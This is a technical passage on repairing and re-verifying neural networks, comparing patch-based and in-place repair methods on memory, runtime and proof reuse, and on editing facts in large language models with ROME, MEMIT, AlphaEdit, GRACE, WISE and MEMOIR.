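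The implementation probably accounts for much of those last two figures, since the parameter count alone does not explain them. At four bytes each, 318 million parameters take about 1.3 GB, and a graphics processor can do that many multiplications in a fraction of a second. For example, each patch in REASSURE's stitching formula uses the largest of its own support and those of all later patches. A program that recomputed these supports for every patch would evaluate 125,250 of them instead of 500.

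### Why the number of inputs matters

In the deeper classifier, only the 100 neurons of the first hidden layer take the pixels as input. Each of the other 700 hidden neurons takes 100 values from the previous layer and has 101 parameters. The support network expresses all 800 hidden neurons as functions of the pixels, so each one needs 785 parameters.

The same formula gives a small patch when the network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu network N2,9 has 300 hidden neurons, more than the example classifier, but only five inputs. A patch for one of its regions has 6 × 305 + 1 = 1,831 parameters, about a ninetieth as many as the classifier's patch. Even so, about 273,000 such patches would fill 2 GB, the size of the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace.

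Fu and Li reduce the count further by removing redundant inequalities. An inequality is redundant if no point violates it while satisfying all the others, which a linear program can check. Removing these inequalities takes polynomial time, and an engineer can do it after the repair.

On the three-input HCAS network, an average of 3.28 of the 125 inequalities remained. Fu and Li report 66 new parameters per region, compared with about 3,000 in the original network. The formula gives 521 before the removal and about 34 after it. Their figure is about twice as large, probably because they count the weights of each ReLU separately. REASSURE uses two ReLUs for each inequality and two for each output, and counting separate weights for each gives 66. Counted this way, the patch for the example classifier would have about 330,000 parameters.

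Removing redundant inequalities helps much less with images. A region in three dimensions usually needs only a few flat sides, but one in 784 dimensions can have hundreds. The 100 neurons in the example classifier's first layer almost certainly have linearly independent weights. If so, for each of their inequalities, some point violates it and satisfies the other 99. None is then redundant given the others, unless the limits on pixel values rule out all such points. A patch that kept only these 100 inequalities would still have 86,351 parameters, almost as many as the original network.

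A program could also avoid most of this storage by recomputing the inequalities from the original network. Each inequality is based on a hidden neuron's sum, computed with the earlier neurons held in the states they had for the faulty input, so running the network with those states fixed gives all 200 sums. For each region, the program would store only the 200 states, at one bit each, and 7,851 numbers for the correction and K. The first layer's sums are the same for every region, so each region after the first would take 10,000 multiplications for its support instead of 156,800. For the 500 regions of the deeper classifier, the patches would shrink from 318 million numbers to about 3.9 million.

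### Patches that start from a hidden layer

In the example classifier, a patch that starts after the first hidden layer has 101 × 110 + 1 = 11,111 parameters, about a fifteenth as many as the pixel-based patch.

The saving is far larger for photographs. Fu and Li added about 500,000 parameters per repair to their modified AlexNet, which has around 60 million. They put this at 0.1% of what a patch from the input layer would need, but the formula suggests a much smaller share. With 150,528 input values and about 650,000 neurons, such a patch would have roughly 98 billion parameters, unless most of its inequalities were redundant.

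### PatchPro's patches

PatchPro needs no support network, because its guard is ordinary program code. In the digit experiments of *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, each patch was a single linear layer from 784 pixels to ten outputs, with 7,850 parameters. The guard also stores the reference image, so each neighbourhood needs 8,634 numbers in total. A thousand repairs need about 8.6 million numbers, 96 times the size of the example classifier.

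For photographs, a patch's size depends on the number of labels and the number of features in the penultimate layer. If the repaired ResNet152 had the usual 2,048 features, each patch for the 200 labels of Tiny ImageNet would have 409,800 parameters. The largest repair used 1,000 patches, which would total about 410 million parameters, several times as many as the network itself. On ACAS Xu, the single patch doubled the size of the network.

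Every patch takes up memory but doesn't necessarily add to running time. The guard can reject a stored image at the first pixel that differs too much, and patches that stay off require no computation. For images outside every neighbourhood, PatchPro may add about 100 patches at once, all for the same label. If the patches are linear layers, their sum is also a linear layer, so a program can compute it for each label in advance and run one patch instead of 100. This doesn't work for patches with hidden layers.

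### Measured running times

Tao and colleagues timed the example classifier on 10,000 images in a single batch on a graphics processor. The original network and APRNN's repair both took 0.2 seconds, PRDNN's repair took 0.35 seconds, and using a hash table of corrected labels took 0.26 seconds. None of these times depends on the number of repairs. Looking up an entry in a hash table takes about as long with a hundred entries as with ten.

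REASSURE's time rose with the number of repaired points. The researchers plotted it for up to 100 points on an axis that runs to 200 seconds, which suggests a slowdown of several hundred times. Multiplications alone would account for a slowdown of about 185 times.

Their region lookup function slowed down even faster, and the time scale for its results runs to 300 seconds for only ten regions. The function solves linear programs for each image, but the regions in this test were five-dimensional boxes, which a guard like PatchPro's could check without linear programs.

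The small differences in running time are weak evidence about larger networks. Running 10,000 images through this classifier takes about 0.9 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a millisecond. Nearly all of the 0.2 seconds must have gone to other work, such as moving data and starting each operation. PRDNN's 75% overhead is therefore a poor guide to how much it would slow a network where arithmetic takes most of the time.

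### When a fixed cost becomes cheaper

Fu and Li note that PRDNN doubles the number of parameters regardless of how many repairs it makes, while their own patches for HCAS are small. But they repaired up to 87 HCAS regions, and at 66 parameters per region, the patches add 5,742 parameters to a network that has 2,830, calculated from its layer sizes. With 43 or more regions, the patches add more parameters than doubling the network would.

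The table compares the patches with a full second copy and with one extra layer, using a layer that connects two hidden layers.

| Network and patch | Numbers stored per repair | Repairs at which a full copy is smaller | Repairs at which one extra layer is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example classifier, REASSURE from the pixels | 164,851 | 1 | 1 |
| Example classifier, REASSURE from the first hidden layer | 11,111 | 9 | 1 |
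| Example classifier, PatchPro | 8,634 | 11 | 2 |
| HCAS, REASSURE without redundant inequalities | 66 | 43 | 10 |
| Modified AlexNet, REASSURE from a hidden layer | About 500,000 | About 120 | 1 |

Patches save memory only when there are few repairs, and mainly when the network has few inputs or the alternative is a full copy of the network. An in-place edit takes less memory than patches even for a single repair.

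### Time to compute the repair

The methods whose repaired networks need the fewest resources to run can take longer to repair many inputs at once. PRDNN and APRNN put all the corrections into shared linear programs. In PRDNN's program, every constraint has a coefficient for each weight in the repaired layer. Correcting 100 digits requires 900 comparisons between labels, so repairing the example classifier's first layer involves about 71 million coefficients, which take up 565 MB at eight bytes each. Repairing the second layer needs about 73 MB.

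REASSURE and PatchPro build a separate patch for each repair. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* gives repair times at a radius of 0.05, with a limit of 10,000 seconds, for the larger of its two fully connected digit classifiers.

| Images repaired | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE | PatchPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 s | 90 s | 1,808 s | 15 s |
| 100 | 24 s | 171 s | 3,674 s | 29 s |
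| 200 | 92 s | 419 s | 7,399 s | 51 s |
| 500 | 658 s | 1,390 s | No result | 291 s |
| 1,000 | 5,499 s | 4,139 s | No result | 1,033 s |

APRNN was the fastest for 50 images, but its running time grew more than eightfold from 500 to 1,000 images. REASSURE needed about 37 seconds per image throughout, so 500 images would have exceeded the time limit.

REASSURE repaired 500 images on the smaller classifier in 3,812 seconds, so 1,000 should have taken about 7,600 seconds, well within the time limit. It again returned no result, probably because of memory.

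## Verifying the network again after a repair

A repair method proves that the new network meets the repair specification. Engineers may already have verified other properties of the old network, such as the remaining safety rules for ACAS Xu. Those proofs carry over only to inputs on which the old and new networks give the same output.

### Which earlier proofs survive

An in-place weight edit can change the output for any input, so every earlier proof may no longer hold. The edit doesn't change the network's architecture, so the same verifier can still check the edited network. If the edit changed only the last layer, the verifier can also reuse its earlier bounds on the hidden neurons.

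A patch leaves a proof intact wherever it is exactly zero. For REASSURE, this is quick to check. With a large enough K, the patch is zero for any input that violates one of the region's inequalities by at least 1/γ. In Fu and Li's two-input example with γ = 10, this happens wherever 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ −0.1. Suppose an earlier proof covers x₁ from 0 to 0.3 and x₂ from 0.8 to 1. The expression 2x₁ − x₂ is at most −0.2 for these inputs, so the proof still holds. If the proof covers x₁ up to 0.5 instead, the expression reaches 0.2, and the verifier has to recheck the inputs for which it exceeds −0.1.

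Rechecking those inputs is harder than the original proof because one patch can add more ReLUs than the original network had. Most of the difficulty is in the transition strip, where the ramps create new linear regions. Inside the repaired region, a single patch adds one affine function to another, so a linear program can check the result.

A hard guard has no strip, so the old proof still holds outside the guarded box, and the verifier checks inside the box using the sum of the network and the patch. PatchPro loses this advantage when it also applies patches to images outside every repaired neighbourhood, because outputs can then change anywhere.

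Some properties can't be checked region by region. A fairness property that compares two people's outputs still holds only if the patch is zero for both. In a vehicle controller, one changed action can lead the vehicle into states that the old safety proof didn't cover, even if the patch is zero in those states.

### Giving a decoupled network to a verifier

A standard verifier assumes that a ReLU neuron's output depends only on that neuron's sum. In a decoupled network, the sum of a different neuron switches a value neuron on and off. The value neuron can also output a negative number or jump from zero, so the verifier's rules for ReLUs give wrong answers.

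A mixed-integer program, which is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe the decoupled network correctly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* explains that some verifiers already encode ReLU networks this way, with the weights as constants and each neuron's on/off state as a 0-or-1 variable. The extension below is a new sketch based on Sotoudeh and Thakur's description of their design.

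Take an activation neuron whose sum z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, and let d be its on/off variable. Two inequalities tie d to the sign of z:

z ≤ u·d and z ≥ l·(1 − d).

If z is positive, d has to be 1, and if z is negative, d has to be 0. The matching value neuron has a sum v between L and U. Its output w must equal v when d is 1 and zero when d is 0:

L·d ≤ w ≤ U·d

v − U·(1 − d) ≤ w ≤ v − L·(1 − d).

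The same inequalities give the activation neuron's own output, with z, l and u in place of v, L and U.

In the two-point repair of the one-input network, the second neuron has z = x − 1 and v = 2.133x − 1. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, z runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and v from 0.067 to 2.2. At x = 1.2, z is 0.2, so d must be 1 and w = v = 1.56. The network's output is −1.92 + 1.56 = −0.36. At x = 0.8, d must be 0, and the output is −1.28.

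The value neurons add no on/off variables. N2,9 has 300 of these variables both before and after decoupling, so the worst-case number of combinations stays the same, although each LP is larger.

At x = 1, both values of d satisfy the constraints, so the verifier includes both −1.6 and −0.467 as possible outputs. This is safe, but it can produce a false alarm because the real network gives only one. Rounding errors are a more serious problem. Solvers allow tiny violations of their constraints, so they may assign the wrong state when z is a millionth above zero. That shifts the output by 1.133 here, though it would hardly matter in an ordinary network.

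If a repair leaves a decoupled network's activation channel unchanged, parts of the old proof remain valid. For example, if two neurons could never both be on for the inputs in question, they still can't. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records impossible combinations like this, called conflicts, and reuses them in later queries that are at least as narrow and on the same network. That rule doesn't cover weight edits, but in a decoupled network, conflicts that follow from the input region and the activation channel alone should carry over, while those that depended on the old outputs would not.

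The rule applies to guarded patches without changes. If a property failed and a patch now covers the faulty part of its input region, the verifier must still prove the property for the rest of the region. This is a narrower query about the original network, so the verifier can reuse every conflict from its failed attempt.

### Reusing a proof after a small weight change

Many verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. If the bound is negative and the verifier finds no real counterexample, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off, and computes a bound for each. The splits form a tree, and the proof is finished when every leaf (a case that isn't split further) has a bound of at least zero.

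Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues reuse this tree after the weights change (*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, 2023). Their tool, IVAN, starts from the old leaves and recomputes only their bounds. This is sound for any new weights, because the leaves together cover every combination of on and off neurons. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bound. In a small example, verifying the changed network from scratch took nine bound computations. Starting from the old leaves took five, and also removing an unhelpful split took three. The method works only if the architecture stays the same, so it suits in-place edits but not patches.

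On image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a verifier that started from scratch, and on ACAS Xu it was 3.8 times as fast. The gains come from hard problems, where the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 in the best case. Easy proofs became slightly slower.

The table shows how the gain depends on the size of the change. The results for pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, come from *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested IVAN on two classifiers of small colour photographs.

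| Change to the weights | IVAN's speed relative to starting from scratch |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 times |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Random change of 2% in every weight | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Random change of 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 times |
| Random change of 10% | 0.6 to 1.1 times |
| Pruning 0.1 to 3% of weights | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Pruning 7% | 0.07 to 0.13 times |
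| Pruning 12% | 0.02 to 0.03 times |

With 12% of the weights pruned, reusing the old tree made verification at least 30 times slower. But the level of pruning at which reuse stops helping varies between networks. IVAN was still faster than verifying from scratch on two classifiers of handwritten digits that had 12% of their weights pruned.

None of these tests used a repaired network. Unlike rounding or random noise, a repair that minimizes the total weight change tends to make large changes to a few weights. There is also no finished proof to reuse for the property that prompted the repair, only a tree that ended in a counterexample.

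Zhang and colleagues' tool, Olive, reuses the same tree but first checks the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. It was much faster than IVAN when the changed network violated the property and about equally fast when it didn't. In a repair loop, Olive should therefore save time over IVAN in the early rounds, while the repair still fails, but not on the final proof.

For an edit to the last layer, the old proof sometimes holds without any new computation. Ugare and colleagues measure the size of the edit as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. They prove that the old tree still settles the property if this size is at most

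m / (c·η),

where m is the old proof's margin and η is the greatest length of the vector of last-hidden-layer values. The constant c depends on the property, and is √2 if it compares two outputs. With a margin of 0.5 and η = 10, the limit is about 0.035.

A repair tool could build this limit into its LP. The sum of the absolute weight changes is at least the size of the edit, so keeping that sum below 0.035 would preserve the old proof. With many proofs to preserve, the tightest limit applies. The LP may then have no solution, and the engineer would have to choose which proofs to redo.

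A verifier can also reuse proofs about a hidden layer's values. Ugare and colleagues describe an earlier tool, FANC, that transfers "proof templates" between similar networks. A template is a set of hidden-layer values that the verifier has already proved lead to an acceptable output. FANC covers only certain kinds of robustness property, and it is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that holds.

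### Proving a property for a range of weights

A verifier can also allow for weight changes in advance. In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) replace each weight with an interval, such as 1.9 to 2.1 instead of 2, and prove the property for all weights in those intervals. The proof holds as long as the updated weights stay inside their intervals, which can be checked by comparing each new weight with the ends of its interval.

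Their main test used a network that predicts human motion and updates its weights at every time step. Each update was small, at most about 0.0005 in their measure of layer change, and the intervals allowed for changes up to five times as large as the largest update. When all layers changed, the average verification time fell from 11.55 seconds to 0.43. When only the last layer changed, combining the intervals with stored results for the earlier layers reduced the time from 11.40 seconds to 0.12.

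Wider intervals allow larger edits but give looser bounds, so the verifier can prove the property on less of the input region. At the width used here, the verified share fell only from 93.7% to 93.1%. A repair that moves a weight by 0.2 or more, like those in the one-input example, would fall far outside these intervals.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* helps explain why the bounds have to be loose. With fixed weights, a verifier's constraints are linear once each neuron is set to on or off. If the weights can vary too, the constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown neuron values. The paper proves that finding an exact answer is then one of the hardest problems in a class concerning polynomial equations and inequalities, even when each weight can vary only within a very small range. Wei and Liu avoid this difficulty by using interval arithmetic, which computes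 bounds instead of an exact answer.

If an edit is too large for either method, a verifier can compare the original and repaired networks. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) bounds the difference between the outputs of two similar networks over a whole input region. If this difference is smaller than the margin in the old proof, the property still holds. A verifier could use one comparison to recheck many old properties that cover the same inputs.

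### When verification and repair alternate

Goldberger and colleagues ran a loop in which each repair starts from the original network and corrects every counterexample found so far. A new repair therefore can't undo an earlier one at those inputs, but it can bring back the error at an input very close to one of them. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, so they suggest a time limit.

The loop must end if each weight can take only finitely many values, as in a network stored with 8-bit weights. Every counterexample rules out at least the current weights, so the same weights never recur. This guarantee is little help in practice, because even ten adjustable 8-bit weights have about 10²⁴ possible settings.

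Decoupling gives a better guarantee, which is that the loop of verification and repair ends. The argument is new here but follows from Sotoudeh and Thakur's results. Suppose the specification sets linear constraints on a bounded region. If a constraint fails somewhere in a linear region, it also fails at one of that region's corners. The verifier returns that corner, and the LP adds the constraint there, using the region's on/off states. All later repairs of that value layer satisfy the constraint at that corner. There are finitely many corners, and edits to the value weights don't move them, so the loop must end with either a proved repair or an LP that has no solution. An LP with no solution proves that no edit of that value layer can satisfy the specification.

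This loop might need only a small share of the corners, whereas PRDNN lists all of them before it starts. The loop could therefore make region repair possible in more than two dimensions, though in the worst case it would still have to visit every corner.

In an ordinary network, the argument works for edits to the last layer but not for edits to hidden layers, because those move the corners. Goldberger and colleagues edited only the last layer of their ACAS Xu network, but the argument still doesn't apply to their run. Their property is satisfied by any of several advisories, and violations of such a property can lie entirely between corners.

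Each round of REASSURE patches a linear region of the original network, which has finitely many such regions. If new patches preserve earlier repairs, as Fu and Li claim, the loop of repair and verification needs at most one round per faulty region. If a new patch breaks a region repaired earlier, that limit no longer holds.

Hard guards interfere with each other only where they overlap. If each round of verification and repair fixes a box of at least some fixed width around the new counterexample, later counterexamples must lie outside that box. Only finitely many points can be that far apart in a bounded region, so the loop ends. A lookup table repairs one point at a time, so its loop could run forever. ReachECO's loop ends because it has finitely many cells, actions and time steps.

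### How many rounds a repair can need

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026) gives complexity results relevant to how long these loops can take. When the new weights come from a finite grid, the verifier's search for a counterexample and the search for weights that correct the listed inputs are both in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Region repair is in Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

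The paper conjectures that region repair is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ. If so, no loop made of these two searches can always finish in a polynomial number of rounds unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The paper proves that a related problem, detecting backdoor triggers made from a finite set of values, is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, and draws the same conclusion there.

The paper also notes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round the result for storage. The rounded weights may no longer solve the repair problem, so an engineer should verify the rounded network that will actually run, even if the repair came with a proof.

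### Keeping a controller's safety certificate

For controllers, a local repair can preserve most of the old safety proof if it also controls what happens when the system enters and leaves the repaired area. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, present a method for this. Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

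- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the unsafe set, one step of the controller leads to a state where B is at most λ times its previous value, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1.

The system starts at or below 0 and can never rise above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

A new obstacle can invalidate the certificate even if the controller hasn't changed. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle, with a margin, and keep the original controller and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside, they look for a new certificate B′, first by using a linear program to adapt the old one without changing the controller. If that fails, they adjust the certificate and the controller together, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box.

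The two certificates must also be compatible at the border. Lv and colleagues multiply B′ by a positive number α to put it on the same scale as B. Suppose B is between −2 and −1 in the states just before the system enters the box, and λ is 0.5. Then αB′ must be at most 0.5 × (−2) = −1 on entry. If B′ is between −0.6 and −0.4 at that point, α must be at least 2.5.

A similar condition applies when the system exits. If B′ is between −0.8 and −0.5 just before the exit, and the λ for B′ is also 0.5, then with α = 2.5 the old certificate must be at most 2.5 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −1 on exit. A larger α makes the entry condition easier to meet and the exit condition harder. A value of 0 or less on exit would be enough for safety, so the test can reject safe repairs.

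Lv and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks with five new obstacles. It restored safety in every case, taking tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch usually failed. Where retraining succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals, which did not have to avoid the new obstacles.

The same border conditions could help verify a guarded patch that corrects a controller's faulty action. But the method assumes the controller's output changes at a bounded rate, so it wouldn't cover a decoupled network whose output jumps inside the box.

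## The same choice in large language models

Model editing corrects single facts or behaviours in a trained language model without retraining it. Some methods change the existing weights, while others leave them alone and add a memory with a guard that controls when it is used. Almost none come with a proof that the edit works, so researchers judge an edit by testing the model on sample questions.

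The tests measure efficacy, generalization and locality. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes "Horacio Coppola" the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Efficacy (also called reliability) is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalization is the share for which it also gives the new answer to a paraphrase, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Locality (or specificity) is the share of other questions, such as when London's clock tower was built, whose answers the edit does not harm.

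### Writing a fact into the weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each of its layers contains a small feed-forward network. ROME (2022) and its successor MEMIT (2023) treat the last weight matrix of that network as a store of facts. The matrix's input vector, called the key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as Grete Stern and marriage. Its output vector, called the value, encodes the answer.

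An edit takes four steps:

1. Find the layers that matter most for recalling the fact.
2. Run the model on the request and record the key.
3. Search for a value that makes the model give the new answer.
4. Change the matrix so that the key produces this value.

The last step is a linear problem because the key is fixed and the matrix only multiplies it. ROME solves it for one fact in one layer, while MEMIT solves it for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

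Editing one fact can change others because facts share weights. Suppose each key has two entries, each value has one, and the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) has to rise by 1. The smallest weight change that does this is (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. But it also raises the value for another fact, with key (1, 0), by 0.6.

MEMIT penalizes changes to the values of stored facts. If the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and all errors count equally, the best compromise is a weight change of (0.3, 0.4). This change makes only half of the requested correction and still shifts the two stored values by 0.3 and 0.4.

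*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a projection that allows changes only in directions perpendicular to every stored key. If (1, 0) is the only stored key, the change has to be a multiple of (0, 1). The change (0, 1.25) makes the full correction, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and leaves the stored value exactly as it was. If the stored keys spanned both dimensions, AlphaEdit couldn't make any edit.

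To find the free directions in a real model, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They multiply the matrix of keys by its transpose and compute the eigenvalues of the result, which measure how large the keys' components are along each direction. AlphaEdit restricts its edits to the directions with small eigenvalues. It protects earlier edits less strictly, with a penalty like MEMIT's.

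Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the protected values unchanged. But the proof requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which are rare in practice, so they count any direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as free. In the example, a second stored key of (0, 0.08) would give its direction an eigenvalue of 0.0064. AlphaEdit would count that direction as free, and the edit would shift the key's value by 0.1.

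The proof also covers only the sampled facts, and the choice of sample can matter greatly. *Moir* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's mathematics and coding scores to almost zero when the directions were estimated from Wikipedia text, but that the scores stayed near their original level with a different estimate.

In Fang and colleagues' own tests, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy and 94.2% generalization after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with about 65% on both for MEMIT. Its specificity on closely related subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

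### Storing corrections beside the model

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents GRACE, a method that stores each correction as a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden vector that enters a chosen layer when the model processes a request it answers incorrectly. The value is a replacement for that layer's output, trained until the model gives the right answer. The radius sets how close another request's vector must be to the key for the correction to apply.

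For every new request, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, GRACE substitutes the stored value; otherwise the model runs unchanged. The radius is therefore a hard guard, but it applies to hidden vectors rather than inputs, as in a REASSURE patch that starts from a hidden layer.

GRACE changes the radii as corrections arrive. Suppose an entry has a radius of 1, new entries also start at 1, and the model fails on a request at a distance of 1.5 from the entry's key. If the request needs the same answer as the entry, GRACE enlarges the entry's radius to 2. If it needs a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys. A request more than 2 away would get its own entry with a radius of 1.

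Merging entries can keep the memory small. In one test, 1,000 edits to a question-answering model needed 137 entries, about 0.35% of the model's parameters. But when every correction was a different sentence, 1,392 edits needed 1,341 entries.

WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a second copy of one weight matrix and writes all edits into that copy. Its guard, called a router, measures how much the two copies' outputs differ for a request. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the model uses the edited copy. The threshold is the smallest difference recorded for any edit, so one edit that produces a small difference lowers the threshold for every request.

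### When the guard misses a paraphrase

A small radius misses paraphrases, while a large one also catches unrelated requests. No radius works well if a paraphrase lies further from the key than an unrelated question does. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because GRACE compares the hidden vectors of single tokens, which may be a poor measure of similarity in meaning. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, GRACE had an efficacy of 93% and a locality of 100%, but it answered only 8% of paraphrases correctly. WISE had an efficacy of 77% and a locality of 100%, and it answered 72% of paraphrases correctly.

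Later evaluations found the same weakness in GRACE and new ones in WISE. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GRACE scored zero on every edit to the model GPT-J because its guard rarely responded to paraphrases. WISE scored 67%, although the editing software's own check had shown success on 141 of 147 edits. The study attributes the gap to the router, which can fail even when the side memory holds the right answer. AlphaEdit, which has no router, scored 89%.

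*Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) improved GRACE's keys by training a small encoder to place rephrased programming requests close together. Many more of them then fell within GRACE's radius, and editing took only about 4% longer. Training the encoder requires examples of paraphrases, whereas the original GRACE needs only the failed request and its correct answer.

### When the model writes its own answer

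Many published scores depend on teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of an answer after being given the correct earlier tokens. A model that would have started with the wrong name can therefore still score well on the remaining tokens. The usual test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later errors.

Yang and colleagues instead put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. They used questions that the unedited models had answered wrongly. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B.

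| Method | Efficacy, usual test, one edit | Efficacy, realistic test, one edit | Efficacy, realistic test, 1,000 edits | Locality, realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

ROME and MEMIT kept about two-thirds of their efficacy after a single edit, but 1,000 edits in sequence ruined the model. GRACE did no damage because it almost never changed an answer. WISE did poorly both at changing answers and at avoiding damage.

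Much of GRACE's failure came from the guard. Adding the instruction reduced GRACE's efficacy from 99.8% to 41.2% even with teacher forcing, and to 3.6% when the model wrote its own answer. The instruction changes the hidden vectors and probably moved them outside the stored radius.

Even when the guard responded, edited models often kept going after a correct answer, for example by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times. Without the instruction, GRACE gave the right answer 99.2% of the time when the test cut the output at the correct length, but only 30.1% of the time when the model ended the output itself. ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% under the same change.

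The 1,000-edit test applied edits one at a time, which puts MEMIT at a disadvantage. MEMIT did better when all the edits were applied in a single batch, but its efficacy was still below 30%. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues designed for long sequences of edits.

### Thousands of edits

*MEMOIR* (2025) compares both designs after 15,000 edits to Llama 3.

| Method | Where the edits go | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
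|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Existing weights | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| GRACE | Separate entries | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| WISE | Side copy of a matrix | 43% | 41% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | Side memory divided among edits | 87% | 78% | 98% |

MEMOIR, the study's own method, uses different parts of its side memory for different edits so that they interfere less. Its results suggest that a guarded memory can handle paraphrases of an edited question while still protecting other answers. But GRACE's 99% efficacy suggests that these tests were closer to the usual kind than to Yang and colleagues' realistic one, so MEMOIR's lead may not hold when the model writes freely.

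A more detailed study, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), also found that AlphaEdit collapses. It reproduced AlphaEdit's main results on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits, with an efficacy of 99.3%, but after 5,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity were all between 49% and 50%. Efficacy in this test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would also score about 50%.

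By 10,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on a safety test, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Someone correcting facts could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Suresh and Hariharan found that GPT-J's efficacy fell to 48% after 5,000 edits but was 98% after 10,000, which they say could be an error in the evaluation. Edited models also wrote incoherent text even when their other scores were high, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the edits or the published code caused it.

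How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. On Gemma 2, its efficacy was only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalization step that rescales the output of each feed-forward network, so that a change to the weights no longer has the linear effect AlphaEdit assumes.

Other evaluations show similar patterns. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), AlphaEdit preserved Llama 3's general abilities well early in a run of 10,000 edits but less well later. RLSEdit, a newer weight editor, preserved more of them. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), GRACE had 100% efficacy on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits but only 13.8% generalization, while WISE scored 97.2% and 22.5%.

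That study reports a locality of 21.6% for GRACE, while *MEMOIR* reports 100%, but the two probably measure locality differently. Some tests compare the edited model's answers with those it gave before editing, while others compare them with the correct answers. In one of Fang and colleagues' tests, even the unedited Llama 3 had a specificity of only 31.9%. Locality scores are therefore comparable only within a study, and are best read alongside the unedited model's score.

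Averaging efficacy, generalization and locality can also mislead, because a method that ignored every edit would still have perfect locality. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that GRACE and WISE seemed to hold up well over long sequences of edits, but only because their locality stayed high while efficacy and generalization fell.

Unlike weight edits, guarded memories also slow the model down. GRACE made a small question-answering model take 1.32 times as long per request, though the delay stayed constant as the memory grew. WISE with a single side copy added about 3% to Llama 2's running time and 0.64% to its parameters.

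### What a proof would need

A formal guarantee would first need a specification of the right output. Linear inequalities are enough to specify a classifier's output, but a language model can state a fact in many acceptable ways, and a new fact can change the answers to other questions. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. GRACE would leave the answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged, and a specification that covered only the edited question would not rule out this mistake.

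The guarantee would also need a region of inputs. The regions in ACAS Xu are simple boxes, but nobody has a set of inequalities that defines a region containing every paraphrase of a question and nothing else. Listing every possible prompt is infeasible, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

Finally, a verifier would have to prove the requirement for the whole region. PatchPro's bounds were already too loose for deep image classifiers with far fewer parameters than most language models. Each token a language model generates also depends on the tokens it has already generated, so the verifier would have to cover every continuation that the prompts in the region could produce.

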